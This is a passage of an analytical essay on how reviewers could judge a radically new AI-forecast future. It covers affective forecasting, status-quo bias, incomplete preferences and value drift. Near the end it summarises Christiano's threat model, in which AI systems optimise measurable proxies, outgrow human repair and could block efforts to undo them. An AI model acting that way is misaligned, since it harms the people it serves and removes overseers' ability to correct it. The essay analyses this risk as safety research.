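Schkade and Kahneman found a similar pattern in a survey of 119 students about people with paraplegia. Students who had never known a paraplegic person estimated that such people were in a bad mood 43% of the time and a good mood 32% of the time. Students with a paraplegic friend or relative estimated 20% and 53%. The comparison wasn't randomized, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment, but it fits what the dialysis patients reported.

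Another person's report is useful because she has had the experience and is enough like the person asking. No such person exists for the example plan. Someone who has lived with one part of it, such as a tenant whose house the state assigned, could report on that part, but a reviewer could not learn how the parts affect one another by combining such reports.

The planner's forecast could substitute for the missing reports, but it may not persuade the reviewers. The women at the speed-dating event preferred their own impressions to a report from someone who had met the man, and the reviewers may be at least as reluctant to trust predicted reports from people who don't exist yet.

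### Attachment to the present

A reviewer might predict her feelings perfectly and still prefer the present simply because it is the present. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard looked for this tendency in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) by reversing Nozick's experience machine thought experiment. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been living in such a machine all their lives by mistake, and that they could now leave or stay. When he told them that in real life they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 46% stayed. Even when he told them that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, half stayed.

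If people cared most about contact with reality, many more of them should have chosen the real life in Monaco. De Brigard argues that people are attached to the life they know, and that this partly explains their reluctance to enter the machine in Nozick's original version. His groups were small, and choosing to stay is not necessarily a bias, since people who leave lose everyone they have known or thought they knew.

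In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), Dan Weijers tried to eliminate the influence of familiarity on people's answers. He described a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, with nearly all his best experiences in the machine, and asked where the stranger should spend the rest of his life. Opinion was close to evenly divided, whereas a large majority refused the machine in a version like Nozick's. Some of those who refused gave reasons that the scenario had ruled out, such as the risk of the machine breaking down. Reviewers of the example plan could easily object to it for reasons ruled out by a forecast they had agreed to accept.

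*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) offers a way to check for attachment to the status quo. If someone thinks that changing some quantity in one direction would be bad, we can ask her whether changing it in the other direction would be bad too. If she says yes, she is claiming that the present level is about the best available, and she should explain why. If she can't, there is reason to suspect that she prefers the present level only because it is the present one.

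A reviewer of a plan to end aging might say that lives much longer than ninety years would be worse for people. She would almost certainly also reject a plan that made everyone age faster and die at about sixty. So she must think that roughly ninety years is best. That could be true, but it would be quite a coincidence, because neither evolution nor medicine was directed at the length of life that is best for people.

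She may have a good answer. Bostrom and Ord allow that a quantity may be well adjusted to its surroundings, or that the disruption and risks of changing it may outweigh the gains. People have arranged careers, pensions and inheritance around lives of a certain length, and rearranging them would be painful. To see whether such disruption is what worries her, they add a second step, the double reversal test. Suppose a pollutant begins to speed up aging, and the government introduces a treatment that keeps people living to about ninety. Decades later the pollutant disappears, so people will live to 130 unless the government withdraws the treatment and returns them to ninety. A reviewer who would not withdraw it has a strong reason to want the treatment now, even without a pollutant.

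None of this commits her to accepting the example plan, because a 130-year life still has an expected end. She could welcome the extra forty years and consistently object to a life with no limit, or to a society in which children are rare. The test is also hard to apply to allocation without prices or elections, because that is not a quantity that can go up or down.

### Beyond felt happiness

The events in these studies were new to the people predicting them, but they happened in familiar surroundings. A professor who lost her post still lived in a country with other universities, and a dialysis patient went home to the same family. People recover partly because the rest of their life continues and takes up their attention. The example plan would change work, friendship and government together, so a reviewer can't use the figures from Texas or Michigan to work out how much to adjust her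 own prediction. Riis and colleagues also accept that there are some conditions people never adapt to.

The studies measured mood and satisfaction, but a reviewer who agrees with Kauppinen will care about more than these. Riis and colleagues mention meaning, achievement and identity, and suggest that healthy people may fear illness partly because of its effects on these. Levine and colleagues describe a study in which people recorded their moods in electronic diaries for several days, months before and months after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The diaries showed no difference, but when asked about the attacks, the same people reported intense anger, sadness and fear. The diaries therefore don't show that the attacks hadn't mattered. Similarly, Ann Richards's supporters would have had no reason to vote for Bush even if they had been told, correctly, that they would be just as happy a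 month after he won.

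## Do human preferences cover radically new worlds?

Ann Richards's supporters knew whom they wanted as governor before anyone asked them. But a reviewer could read the entire forecast for the example plan and still have no preference between the world it describes and this one. More careful questioning wouldn't uncover a preference, because there would be no fact about what she preferred until she made up her mind.

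Standard utility theory excludes this possibility by assumption. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences obey four axioms acts as if she were maximizing the expected value of a utility function. The first axiom, completeness, is that given any two options *A* and *B*, a person prefers *A*, prefers *B*, or values them equally. The second, transitivity, is that if she prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*, she prefers *A* to *C*. The other two concern how preferences respond to probabilities.

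Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that real people violate completeness and that rationality doesn't require it. In one of their examples, a person must either stay in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, or emigrate to a country with material security and no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without regarding them as equally good. They call this a preferential gap and cite experiments by Cettolin and Riedl and by Nielsen and Rigotti as evidence that such gaps exist. The example plan offers a similar exchange, but people can't visit its outcome before deciding, as the emigrant can visit the other country.

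### Preferences made on the spot

In the early 1970s the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people's preferences between two bets can depend on whether they choose between the bets or put a price on each. For example, a 90% chance of winning $10 and a 10% chance of winning $90 are both worth $9 on average. When people choose between bets like these, many take the safer one. But when they name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, many of the same people ask more for the long shot, so it's hard to say which bet they really prefer. A common explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning it.

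Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, describe a similar reversal involving two politicians. One would bring 1,000 jobs to the district, while the other would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drink-driving. People who judged the candidates separately thought better of the first, presumably because it is hard to know whether 1,000 jobs is a lot, but people who compared them side by side preferred the second. A committee might likewise judge the example plan differently depending on whether it reads the plan's forecast alone or next to a forecast for the present way of life.

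Their own first experiment involved 55 business students at MIT and six products with an average retail price of about $70. The students said whether they would buy each product for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. A random device determined which of the two answers would count for a real sale, so the students had a reason to take both seriously. The digits are obviously irrelevant to the value of a bottle of wine, but they had a large effect on the students' answers:

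| Average maximum price | Students with the lowest fifth of numbers | Students with the highest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |

Students with high numbers would pay more for the average wine than students with low numbers would pay for the rare one. But more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one, so they knew which item they valued more without knowing how much each was worth to them.

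To check that earlier participants had not just lacked information about the products, Ariely and colleagues played a 30-second high-pitched scream through headphones to 132 people, mostly students. Some first considered whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents, others considered 50 cents, and the rest saw no figure. All then stated the lowest payment they would accept for hearing it again for various lengths of time. On average, the 50-cent group wanted 59.60 cents, the 10-cent group wanted 39.82, and the group that saw no figure wanted 43.87. Hearing the sound repeatedly did not reduce the effect. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the experiment in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* and found a smaller effect.

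L. A. Paul's argument about parenthood assumes that people who have had an experience know its value to them. These results suggest that they may know only whether they like it more than something similar. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* raises a more basic doubt, which is whether people can always tell if a familiar activity is pleasant at all. (In Mark Twain's novel, Tom gets his friends to pay for the privilege of whitewashing a fence.)

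Ariely and colleagues suggest that people often have a range of acceptable prices rather than one exact price. When an offer falls within that range, they still have to answer, and they then treat their answer as a precedent. Someone who has agreed to pay $25 for an average wine will offer more for a rare one, so her later choices will look as though they came from settled preferences. Committees may well do the same. If reviewers approve a plan that abolishes elections in return for ten extra years of healthy life, they will probably use that trade as the standard for judging the next plan.

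Comparing the example plan with the present is more like naming a price than ranking two wines. If two versions of the plan differed only in how long people wait for a house, a reviewer could easily say that the one with shorter waits is better. But to compare either version with the present, she has to decide how much of one valuable thing is worth giving up for another, which she may never have had to do before.

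### Choosing between unranked worlds

Suppose a reviewer rates each world from 0 to 10 for health and comfort, and again for self-government, meaning how far people decide things together. The present scores 5 and 5, and the example plan scores 9 and 2. The planner then produces an improved plan with better medicine and a few elected councils, which scores 9.5 and 2.5. Let *h* be the weight she gives to health and comfort, so that a world's overall score is

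*h* × health and comfort + (1 − *h*) × self-government.

She thinks any weight from 0.3 to 0.6 is reasonable, and has no grounds for choosing one weight in that range over another.

| | Health and comfort | Self-government | Score if *h* = 0.3 | Score if *h* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Example plan | 9 | 2 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| Improved plan | 9.5 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 6.7 |
| Compromise | 6.5 | 4 | 4.75 | 5.5 |

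The improved plan scores half a point higher than the example plan at every weight. But both plans score lower than the present at a weight of 0.3 and higher at 0.6, so she can't rank either against it. She doesn't value the example plan and the present equally, because if she did, even a slight improvement to the plan would make her prefer it to the present. She would prefer a plan with a larger improvement, such as one scoring 10 and 3, which would get 5.1 even at the lowest weight.

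She can still reject the example plan, because the improved one is available and beats it on both scales. That leaves the improved plan and the present. A permissive rule would let her choose any option that no other single option beats at every weight, so she could pick either. A stricter rule would let her choose only an option that comes first at some acceptable weight. The two rules can disagree about a compromise, such as a fourth option with slower medical progress and more elected councils that scores 6.5 and 4. The present beats it when *h* is below 0.4, and the improved plan beats it when *h* is above one third. Neither beats it throughout the range, so the permissive rule allows it. But at every weight at least one of them beats it, so the stricter rule forbids it.

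A more cautious rule would keep the present unless the alternative is better at every acceptable weight. This makes sense if a mistake would be hard to reverse, but the result depends on where people start, because a society already living under the improved plan would use the same rule to keep it. Anyone who distrusts attachment to the status quo, as Bostrom and Ord do, will want a further reason for the rule.

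Philosophers who defend completeness argue that people with gaps in their preferences can make a series of permissible choices and end up worse off. Suppose a society has adopted the improved plan. One government returns to the old way of life, and a later government adopts the original example plan. Both choices are permissible because the old way of life is unranked against either plan, but society now has a worse version of the plan it gave up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply, following Elliott Thornley and others, that this can't happen to anyone who refuses options worse than something they have already turned down. One person with a good memory could follow that rule, but governments thirty years apart would have to record what their predecessors gave up and agree to treat that record as binding.

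A planner could also fill the gap in the reviewers' preferences itself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry that a system built to treat some form of society as best would steer people towards it before they had formed a preference of their own. They therefore suggest building systems that rank possible courses of events within a given context but not across contexts. If we count each form of society as a context, such a planner would look for the best version of the example plan and the best version of the present, and would have no tendency to bring about one or the other. They admit that nobody yet knows how to engineer this on a large scale.

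### When concepts come apart

The reviewer could score the plans only because she assumed her two scales still applied to them. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) asks what an artificial agent should do when such an assumption fails. Suppose engineers build a machine to keep a room at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. The machine then replaces its classical model of physics with a quantum one, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. Its goal may now refer to things the new model doesn't contain. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, and notes that people face them too.

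De Blanc illustrates his solution with an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers there are five cells. De Blanc wrote a program that searches for the translation between the two models that best preserves their structure, so that moving and looking have nearly the same results in both. The program matches the old right-hand end with the new one, so the agent keeps its goal. The new middle cell has no counterpart, so the program treats it as the old second cell with probability 0.503 and the old third cell with probability 0.496.

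Suppose the goal had been to stand in the third cell from the left. In the old corridor this was also the second cell from the right, but in the new one the two are different cells. De Blanc's translation would give full value to the second cell from the right and about half to the third from the left. The agent would then be in the wrong place if the engineer had meant "third from the left", but she might never have distinguished the two descriptions, in which case she wouldn't know where she wanted it to stand.

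The example plan would do this to many laws. A judge who sentences a man to prison for life expects him to stay there until he dies, and also expects that to take a few decades. Once aging ends, the two expectations conflict. AI safety researchers call it model splintering when a change of model makes a previously clear idea ambiguous. The change causes no problem if all the natural ways of applying the old idea agree about the cases that come up. If they disagree, and the life sentence is clear to the judge but not to an AI system, the system can ask her what she meant. But if she has never thought about prisoners who don't age, her answer will be a new decision.

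Some ambiguities disappear when people ask where a thing came from. It may be unclear whether an object that an AI system assembled from atoms is a strawberry. Christiano and colleagues point out that people can ask for one picked from a plant that grew from the seed of an earlier plant, and so on back to plants that existed before the system did anything strange. Reviewers could use the same method to ask whether a person in year thirty is really the woman who entered the simulated environments in year two. The method won't help them judge the allocation of houses without prices, because that didn't develop from anything familiar.

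The overseers in the miasma example misunderstood influenza, but learning about viruses probably wouldn't have changed their values much. They wanted to avoid the disease and cared about bad air only because they thought it was the cause. Similarly, a reviewer who values elections only because they remove bad rulers can ask the planner how the new system would deal with bad decisions. If she values deciding things together for its own sake, she has no further aim to appeal to and will have to judge whether complaining to an allocation system is close enough to deciding together.

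### Possibilities nobody had considered

Sometimes a person's concepts still apply, but she learns of a possibility she had never considered. Decision theorists call this growing awareness. The best-known proposal for updating her probabilities is Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø's *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013). Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has either influenza, with probability 0.6, or a cold, with probability 0.4. She then hears about a new virus and gives it a probability of 0.2. Under their theory, influenza and a cold keep their ratio of three to two, so their probabilities fall to 0.48 and 0.32.

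The theory treats values similarly. When a person becomes aware of a new outcome, her preferences among familiar outcomes stay the same, but they don't determine the new outcome's utility. That utility comes from the preferences she has after becoming aware of it. So even if a reviewer's preferences extend to new outcomes as Karni and Vierø describe, she still has to work out how good the new world is.

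Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, doubt that becoming aware of a new possibility always leaves the relative likelihood of the old ones unchanged. They imagine a person who sees his partner enter his best friend's house when she had said she was working late. He thinks an affair is much more likely than an innocent friendship. Then someone suggests that the two might be planning his surprise party, which he hadn't thought of, and an affair now seems less likely to him relative to an innocent friendship.

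Values can probably shift in the same way. A reviewer may have ranked a dull job above idleness all her life because those were the alternatives she knew. After reading about a society where people do absorbing unpaid work, she may decide that she disliked having nothing worth doing, not idleness itself. If so, the forecast has changed her opinion of the present, and she can't treat the 5 she gave the present as a fixed point.

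### Made or extended?

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people construct preferences through interaction and do not merely reveal them. An AI system that aims only to satisfy expressed preferences could therefore succeed either by respecting people's choices or by shaping what they come to want, and checking whether they got what they asked for wouldn't distinguish between them. Honesty only partly solves this problem, because even an honest planner must show reviewers something first, and that may affect what they end up wanting if their preferences are as malleable as the prices Ariely's students gave.

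On the opposing view, people have values that are more stable than their preferences and that they can extend to new cases. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer a model of how this might work. A person first evaluates each option by separate concepts, such as health or beauty. She then weighs these evaluations against each other and ranks the options where she can, leaving the others unranked. Finally, she chooses. A preference formed this way can be new without being arbitrary, because she has reasons for it. In the example with two scales, the reviewer completed the first step but could not do the second.

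One could test how far each view is right by giving several panels the same forecast in different orders, with different figures mentioned at the start. If the panels agreed, their judgments would rest on something more stable than the wording of the questions, though possibly only on a shared culture. If their verdicts followed the starting figures, they would be forming their preferences as they answered. The experiments with wine and keyboards suggest a mixed result, with the panels agreeing that the improved plan is better than the original but disagreeing about how much self-government is worth.

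Extending old values also works better for some changes than for others. A person who learns that a drug is poisonous and stops wanting it has the same values as before but better information. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues contrast this with genuine value change, as when someone adopts a new way of life or adapts to an oppressive one. Her later preferences are no better informed than her earlier ones. Living under the example plan would probably involve both kinds of change, and people in year thirty might struggle to tell which kind had produced a given opinion.

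Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that matching a user's preferences is a suitable aim only for AI systems with a narrow scope, such as trip planners. More generally, they want each system to follow standards that suit its social role and are negotiated by the people it affects. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) supports their criticism of what they call preferentism and adopts the term. It criticizes even methods designed to represent many points of view for treating preferences, and the unexamined values behind them, as uniform and unchanging.

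The remedy is more controversial. *Position* (2026), which argues that AI should follow people's aspirations and not their flaws, also rejects preferentism but criticizes negotiated standards. It objects mainly that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often damage societies, and that people who hold harmful values may negotiate standards that endorse those values. It proposes a minimum set of properties that no AI system may violate, with wide room for disagreement beyond that.

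A negotiation could produce a decision where the reviewers' preferences don't, although nobody who has lived under the example plan could take part. A floor would be quicker to apply and would rule out a plan that forced people into the simulated environments, but someone has to decide whether it includes elections. If it does, the example plan fails whatever else it offers. If it doesn't, the reviewers still have to compare 5 and 5 with 9.5 and 2.5.

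## Would people of past centuries have endorsed the present?

A reviewer with no clear preference about the example plan might look for a precedent. The present was once an unfamiliar future too, and many people in 1780 would probably have rejected it if they had read an accurate forecast. If rejecting it would have been a mistake, today's reviewers may be about to make a similar one.

### Franklin's visit

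In *Eutopia is Scary* (2009), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines dropping Benjamin Franklin into the early twenty-first century. He expects that Franklin would agree life had improved, but would also find it amazing, disgusting and frightening. Yudkowsky thinks a good future would affect us the same way if we arrived without time to adapt. The changes that made it better would disturb us, even if it had no hidden flaw.

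He also warns against inferring that a change is an improvement because it shocks us. Most possible changes make things worse, and only a few of those that would disturb us are improvements. As an invented example, suppose that 90% of good radical futures would shock a reviewer and 95% of bad ones would. If she starts out thinking a plan has a 50% chance of being good, her shock should lower that to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.475), or about 49%. If she starts at 10%, it should fall to about 9.5%. Her shock is almost no evidence either way, so she has to judge the plan on other grounds.

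In *Building Weirdtopia*, Yudkowsky suggests an exercise for loosening one's assumptions. Utopias and dystopias both confirm what their author already believed, so he asks for a third world, a Weirdtopia, that offends the author's values but is still arguably better than the utopia. In his utopia for science, every child over nine understands Newton's physics. In the dystopia, the government bans stem cell research. In the Weirdtopia, people keep science secret to avoid spoiling the surprise, and go through frightening initiation rituals for the chance to make discoveries others have already made. He adds that many such ideas are bad and that some of our present values are right.

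When he invented a whole world this way, he began to think that getting rid of textbooks might really be a good idea. This may have been an insight, or he may have grown fond of something he had spent a long time imagining. He suspected that this danger was general and advised against picturing a better future in too much detail. That advice is hard to follow for reviewers who have to read a long forecast.

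Some of the shock may come from the description rather than the world itself. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky reports asking several hundred people to rate utopias, some from books and some of his own. None averaged as high as 4 out of 5. He thinks detailed utopias sound dull because they lack conflict, homogeneous because it is hard to describe many ways of living at once, and alien because readers would miss things about their own lives that they couldn't easily list. The novel *Walden Two* offers a four-hour working day with plenty of time for music and tennis, but Karnofsky pictured fake smiles when he read it. His best-rated utopia mostly promised freedom and left out the details, which made it hard to picture.

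Scott Alexander sets a stricter test in *Book Review*, on Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, a book about a world with no practical problems left. He wants a story set in such a world whose characters outsiders would recognise as happy and leading meaningful lives, and he isn't sure he could write one. The test seems too strict to deserve much weight, since novelists have trouble writing contented characters in any century.

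Karnofsky suspects that a description of today's world would have sounded horrible to most people a thousand years ago, or even fifty. As a check, reviewers could ask the planner to describe the present for readers in 1926, in the same format as the example plan, and see whether they find that description off-putting too.

### What past people hoped for

Franklin would probably have welcomed the first part of the example plan. In the letter that his editor Alan Houston titles *To Joseph Priestly (8 February 1780)*, he tells the chemist that he sometimes regrets having been born so soon. He writes that people might learn to remove the weight of large objects, that farms might double their produce with less labour, and that medicine might prevent or cure all diseases, "not excepting even that of Old Age". *A Time Machine* (Futility Closet, 2013) recounts his wish to spend a century in a cask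 of Madeira with a few friends and wake up to see what had become of America. Gizmodo quotes a letter of 1788 in which he hopes people might live as long as the patriarchs in Genesis.

Most of these are hopes for more of what he already valued. He also wished that moral science would improve as quickly, so that men would "cease to be Wolves to one another", but he didn't say what this would mean for marriage, worship or the vote. Four years later the minister Richard Price, in *Observations on the Importance of the American Revolution*, predicted improvements that people could not yet suspect were possible. Someone who expects surprises is better prepared than someone who doesn't, but he still can't say in advance whether he will approve of them.

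In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century the standard of living in progressive countries would be four to eight times higher, and that people might work fifteen hours a week. He also expected people to regard the love of money as a disorder and return to older religious teachings against avarice, which his own generation had set aside because avarice was useful. He thought this would be an improvement, but he dreaded the transition, because people brought up to strive would not know what to do with their leisure. A reviewer could easily feel the same mixture of approval and dread about the example plan.

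Keynes's guess of a fifteen-hour week was reasonable, since the average full-time week in America had fallen from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930. According to Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*, he did not foresee that hours would stop falling in the 1980s or that the well-off would take most of the later productivity gains. He noticed that prosperous wives had lost their traditional tasks, and he worried about their nerves, but he didn't mention that they might take jobs.

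### Four changes

If people in the past disapproved of something we now do, either they or we may be mistaken. One way to tell is to ask whether we have reasons for it that they could have followed. The table gives rough answers for Britain and America in about 1780.

| Feature of the present | Would people then have rejected it? | Do we have reasons they could have followed? |
|---|---|---|
| Abolition of slavery | Many free people would; enslaved people would not | Yes |
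| Decline of religion | Nearly everyone would | For tolerating unbelief, some; for unbelief itself, few |
| Contraception | Most would, at least in public | Yes, though they would have given them less weight |
| Factory farming | Probably few would, if told only that meat was cheap | For cheap food, yes; for how we treat the animals, hardly any |

Benjamin Franklin owned slaves, and his newspaper carried advertisements for slaves. But in August 1772 he wrote to the Quaker campaigner Anthony Benezet about the slave trade, and by 1787 he was president of an abolition society. He didn't need new concepts to change his mind. Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, had already protested against slavery in 1688 by appealing to the rule that people should treat others as they would like to be treated. Slaveholders accepted that rule and understood the argument, even if they didn't act on it. This makes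 abolition the clearest case in which we can reject the judgment of people in the past.

The decline of religion is harder to defend to the people who would have hated it. John Locke argued in 1689 that force can't produce sincere belief, which a devout reader could accept, but Locke refused toleration to atheists. A man who thinks salvation depends on faith would see today's empty churches as a disaster. To change his mind, we would have to persuade him that he was wrong about God. His verdict therefore depends on a factual belief about God, and a perfect forecast of church attendance wouldn't change it.

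The reasons for using contraception were familiar in past centuries, but people later weighed them differently. People in 1780 knew that childbirth could kill and that some families couldn't feed another child. But Franklin, whose father had seventeen children, was pleased at how fast the American population was growing. In 1930, Keynes named the power to control population as one of four conditions for reaching what he called economic bliss. That same year, the Anglican bishops allowed married couples to use contraception, which they had condemned ten years earlier, in some circumstances.

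Factory farming is the most worrying of the four, because it produces more food for less labour, which is almost exactly what Franklin asked Priestley for. Some people at the time could have seen what was wrong with it. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1789 that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer. Franklin himself had been a vegetarian as a young man and thought catching fish was a kind of murder. But when he smelled cod frying, he decided he could eat it because big fish eat smaller ones. He joked in his *Autobiography* that a reasonable creature can find a reason for anything it wants to do.

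The joke applies to reviewers in two ways. They should examine the parts of a plan that they like as carefully as those that shock them, since a future can satisfy people's stated hopes by terrible means. They should also be wary of reasons that people find just when they want them. Suppose people in year thirty of the example plan defend the lack of elections by saying that nobody now loses a home because a neighbour has more political influence. A reviewer can weigh that reason today. If they say only that they no longer see the point of voting, the reviewer learns that their values have changed, but not whether the change was good.

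### Drift or progress?

The argument from Franklin works only if the present really is better than 1780, and we judge that by present standards. Suppose a society's values are a point on a line, and the point moves one step left or right at random each generation. After *n* generations, it is typically about the square root of *n* steps from where it started, so ancestors four generations back are about two steps from the present and those sixteen back about four. A generation that assumes its own values are correct will therefore tend to see history as a long approach to the truth, even though the steps were random.

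The economist Robin Hanson thinks much of the recent change in our values may be drift of this sort. In his essays on culture, he treats norms as evolving under selection, much as genes do. For most of history there were many small societies whose customs changed slowly, and famine or conquest eliminated societies with harmful customs. Trade and mass media have since merged these societies into a few large cultures. Wealth and peace have weakened the selection, and customs now change much faster. Hanson therefore expects harmful norms to accumulate, and his main example is that birth rates in most rich countries have fallen too low to keep the population stable. If he is right, our approval of the present is poor evidence that people in 1780 would have been wrong to reject it. But his test is whether a culture survives, which doesn't show that its norms are good, since slavery lasted through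 thousands of years of the selection he describes.

Believers in moral progress reply that the changes have not been random. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites the abolition of slavery and the end of inhumane punishments as examples of progress. Both changes extended concern to people whom earlier generations had left out. Reformers often achieved such changes by correcting a factual mistake, such as the belief that some races felt less pain, or by removing an exception to a rule that everyone already accepted. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, whose work *ProgressGym* draws on, argue that people who are safe from hunger, disease and attack are more willing to care about outsiders. Hanson thinks this security has let our norms go astray, whereas Buchanan and Powell think it made better norms possible. But people today chose the examples of progress, and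 a traditionalist could list examples of decline, such as the loneliness of the old.

Both accounts may be right about different changes. Abolitionists argued for generations in terms their opponents understood, so drift is a poor explanation of their success. But hardly anyone argued that the population of rich countries should shrink. The decline followed from millions of private decisions, and even people who defend each of those decisions may regret the combined result. For each part of the example plan, reviewers could therefore ask the planner whether people would come to accept it because of arguments or because the alternatives had disappeared.

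Benjamin Franklin's first reaction to the present would not have been his final one. He changed his mind about slavery, and he might have accepted more of the present after living in it for a few years and asking questions. Whether slow exposure improves people's judgment or only wears down their resistance is a separate problem.

### Models of past judgment

Researchers can't ask people of past centuries about the present, but they have begun to build language models, AI systems that learn to produce text, from the writing of particular periods. For *ProgressGym*, Qiu and colleagues took two versions of Llama 3, a modern model, and trained them further on texts from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. Religious content in the texts followed a plausible trend, peaking in the sixteenth century and dropping sharply after the seventeenth. But Qiu and colleagues admit that the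 models had limited ability to reflect how values had changed. One likely reason is that Llama 3 had already learned from modern text.

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether an AI system could anticipate moral progress, scoring it by how close its values came to those of the models for later centuries. This score counts later values as better, although they say they assume nothing about the direction of progress. A system could therefore score very well by correctly predicting changes that were only drift.

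Since 2025, developers have trained models from scratch on old text alone to avoid modern influence. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, used 54 billion tokens, or word fragments, and wrote a test based on 2,344 historical events, partly to check that the model did not know about events later than its training text. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a similar model for classical Chinese, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes several for Polish. When the Polish researchers gave two of their models a period phrase about Jews in Galicia, the smaller one produced the hostile stereotype of a tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one imitated a population report and invented contradictory numbers, giving the province 700,000 foreign Jews and, three lines away, only 82,000 Jews in total. A model can evidently reproduce the prejudices of a period without being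 reliable about anything else in it.

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 240 people to chat with either Talkie, a language model trained only on English text from before 1930, or a current model. Participants also guessed how their model would complete sentences adapted from old opinion polls, including a 1936 question about married women who take paid jobs when their husbands can support them. Before the session, those assigned to Talkie rated people of a century ago 0.80 points higher than people today, on a seven-point scale, for how much they valued being kind, honest, nice and good. Afterwards, they rated the two almost equally. In the group that used the current model, the gap barely changed, from 0.61 to 0.54.

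Participants' ratings of people today hadn't changed, but they had come to think less of the past, which they were judging by present standards. Someone in 1930 who wanted married women to stay at home may have thought he was being kind. Yakura and colleagues say that talking to Talkie can't establish what people in 1930 believed. They also point out that Talkie differs from the modern model in style and ability as well as knowledge, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the effect.

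Asking for "the" view of a period is a mistake. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Chronologic* that people in 1876 differed among themselves as much as people do in 2026. Their 866 test questions, based on texts from 1831 to 1930, therefore usually specify who is speaking. One is about how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. A colonial commission gave him much of the credit in 1882, but an Indian nationalist historian wrote in 1922 that Indians had introduced it themselves, well before Macaulay's famous memorandum. Models trained only on historical text were best at recognising which answers fitted the period. Commercial models were better at writing answers, though no model's were fully convincing.

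A good model of this kind could still help with the table above. If a model trained on nothing written after 1780 produced an argument for some present practice, that would be evidence that people at the time could have followed the argument, though it would not show that it would have persuaded them. The training text also comes from people who got into print. Underwood and colleagues added the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man to their sources, but enslaved people, whose opinion of abolition matters most, left few such books.

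## What happens when reviewers rely on measurable indicators?

Reviewers who find no answer in history or in their own preferences can still look at the numbers in the forecast. Suppose the planner predicts that people under the example plan will live for several hundred years on average, that crime will almost disappear, and that people will rate their satisfaction with life at 9 out of 10. Even a reviewer who doesn't know whether she wants that world can easily judge that longer lives and less crime are better. She may be tempted to add up these judgments and approve the plan.

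Each of these numbers is an indicator, a measurable quantity that stands in for something the reviewer cares about. She might use the crime rate to judge safety, or satisfaction to judge whether people have good lives. Indicators seem to suit unfamiliar worlds because people can count deaths anywhere, but some are hard to apply there. The example plan abolishes prices, so nobody in year thirty has an income in the usual sense. To report incomes, the planner would have to estimate what people's houses and medicine would have cost today.

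### Getting what people can measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano describes where reliance on measurable indicators could lead. He starts by comparing two tasks. A campaigner who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error isn't enough for helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning can search through enormous numbers of strategies, so it will improve persuasion much faster than it improves that kind of help.

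Institutions already favour goals they can measure. As they adopt the new methods, human reasoning about the future loses influence to systems that pursue measurable goals, and the measures reflect what people wanted less and less. Police forces, for example, start by reducing complaints and making people feel safer, but eventually suppress complaints and hide their own failures. For a while people notice and repair the measures. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for them, and they have to leave the repairs to automated trial and error, which also pursues something measurable. By the time anyone attempts large-scale reform, millions of systems with simple goals are working against it. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, because many of them really will be getting richer.

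Critics asked why people couldn't keep working on the problem and replace bad systems with better ones. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano compared the situation to delegating work to 100 billion employees who are together much more powerful than humanity. People would have no alternative to them, and the employees could prevent people from undoing the change. He has also replied that change may be too fast for research to keep up, and that the slow decline could end abruptly if people tried to resist. One reader pointed out that the process doesn't depend on bad motives. If politicians support organisations according to simple metrics, the organisations that pursue those metrics will do better than those that pursue what the politicians actually want.

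An honest planner would prevent part of this problem. Christiano contrasts reducing reported crime with preventing crime, and improving reported satisfaction with helping someone live a good life. The planner could forecast all crimes, including unreported ones, so reviewers would not depend on police figures. But it can't forecast how many people will live good lives until someone decides what a good life is. If reviewers choose among thousands of plans by reported satisfaction, the plan that scores highest may not help people live good lives, even if every forecast the reviewers read was true.

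### Four goods and two indicators

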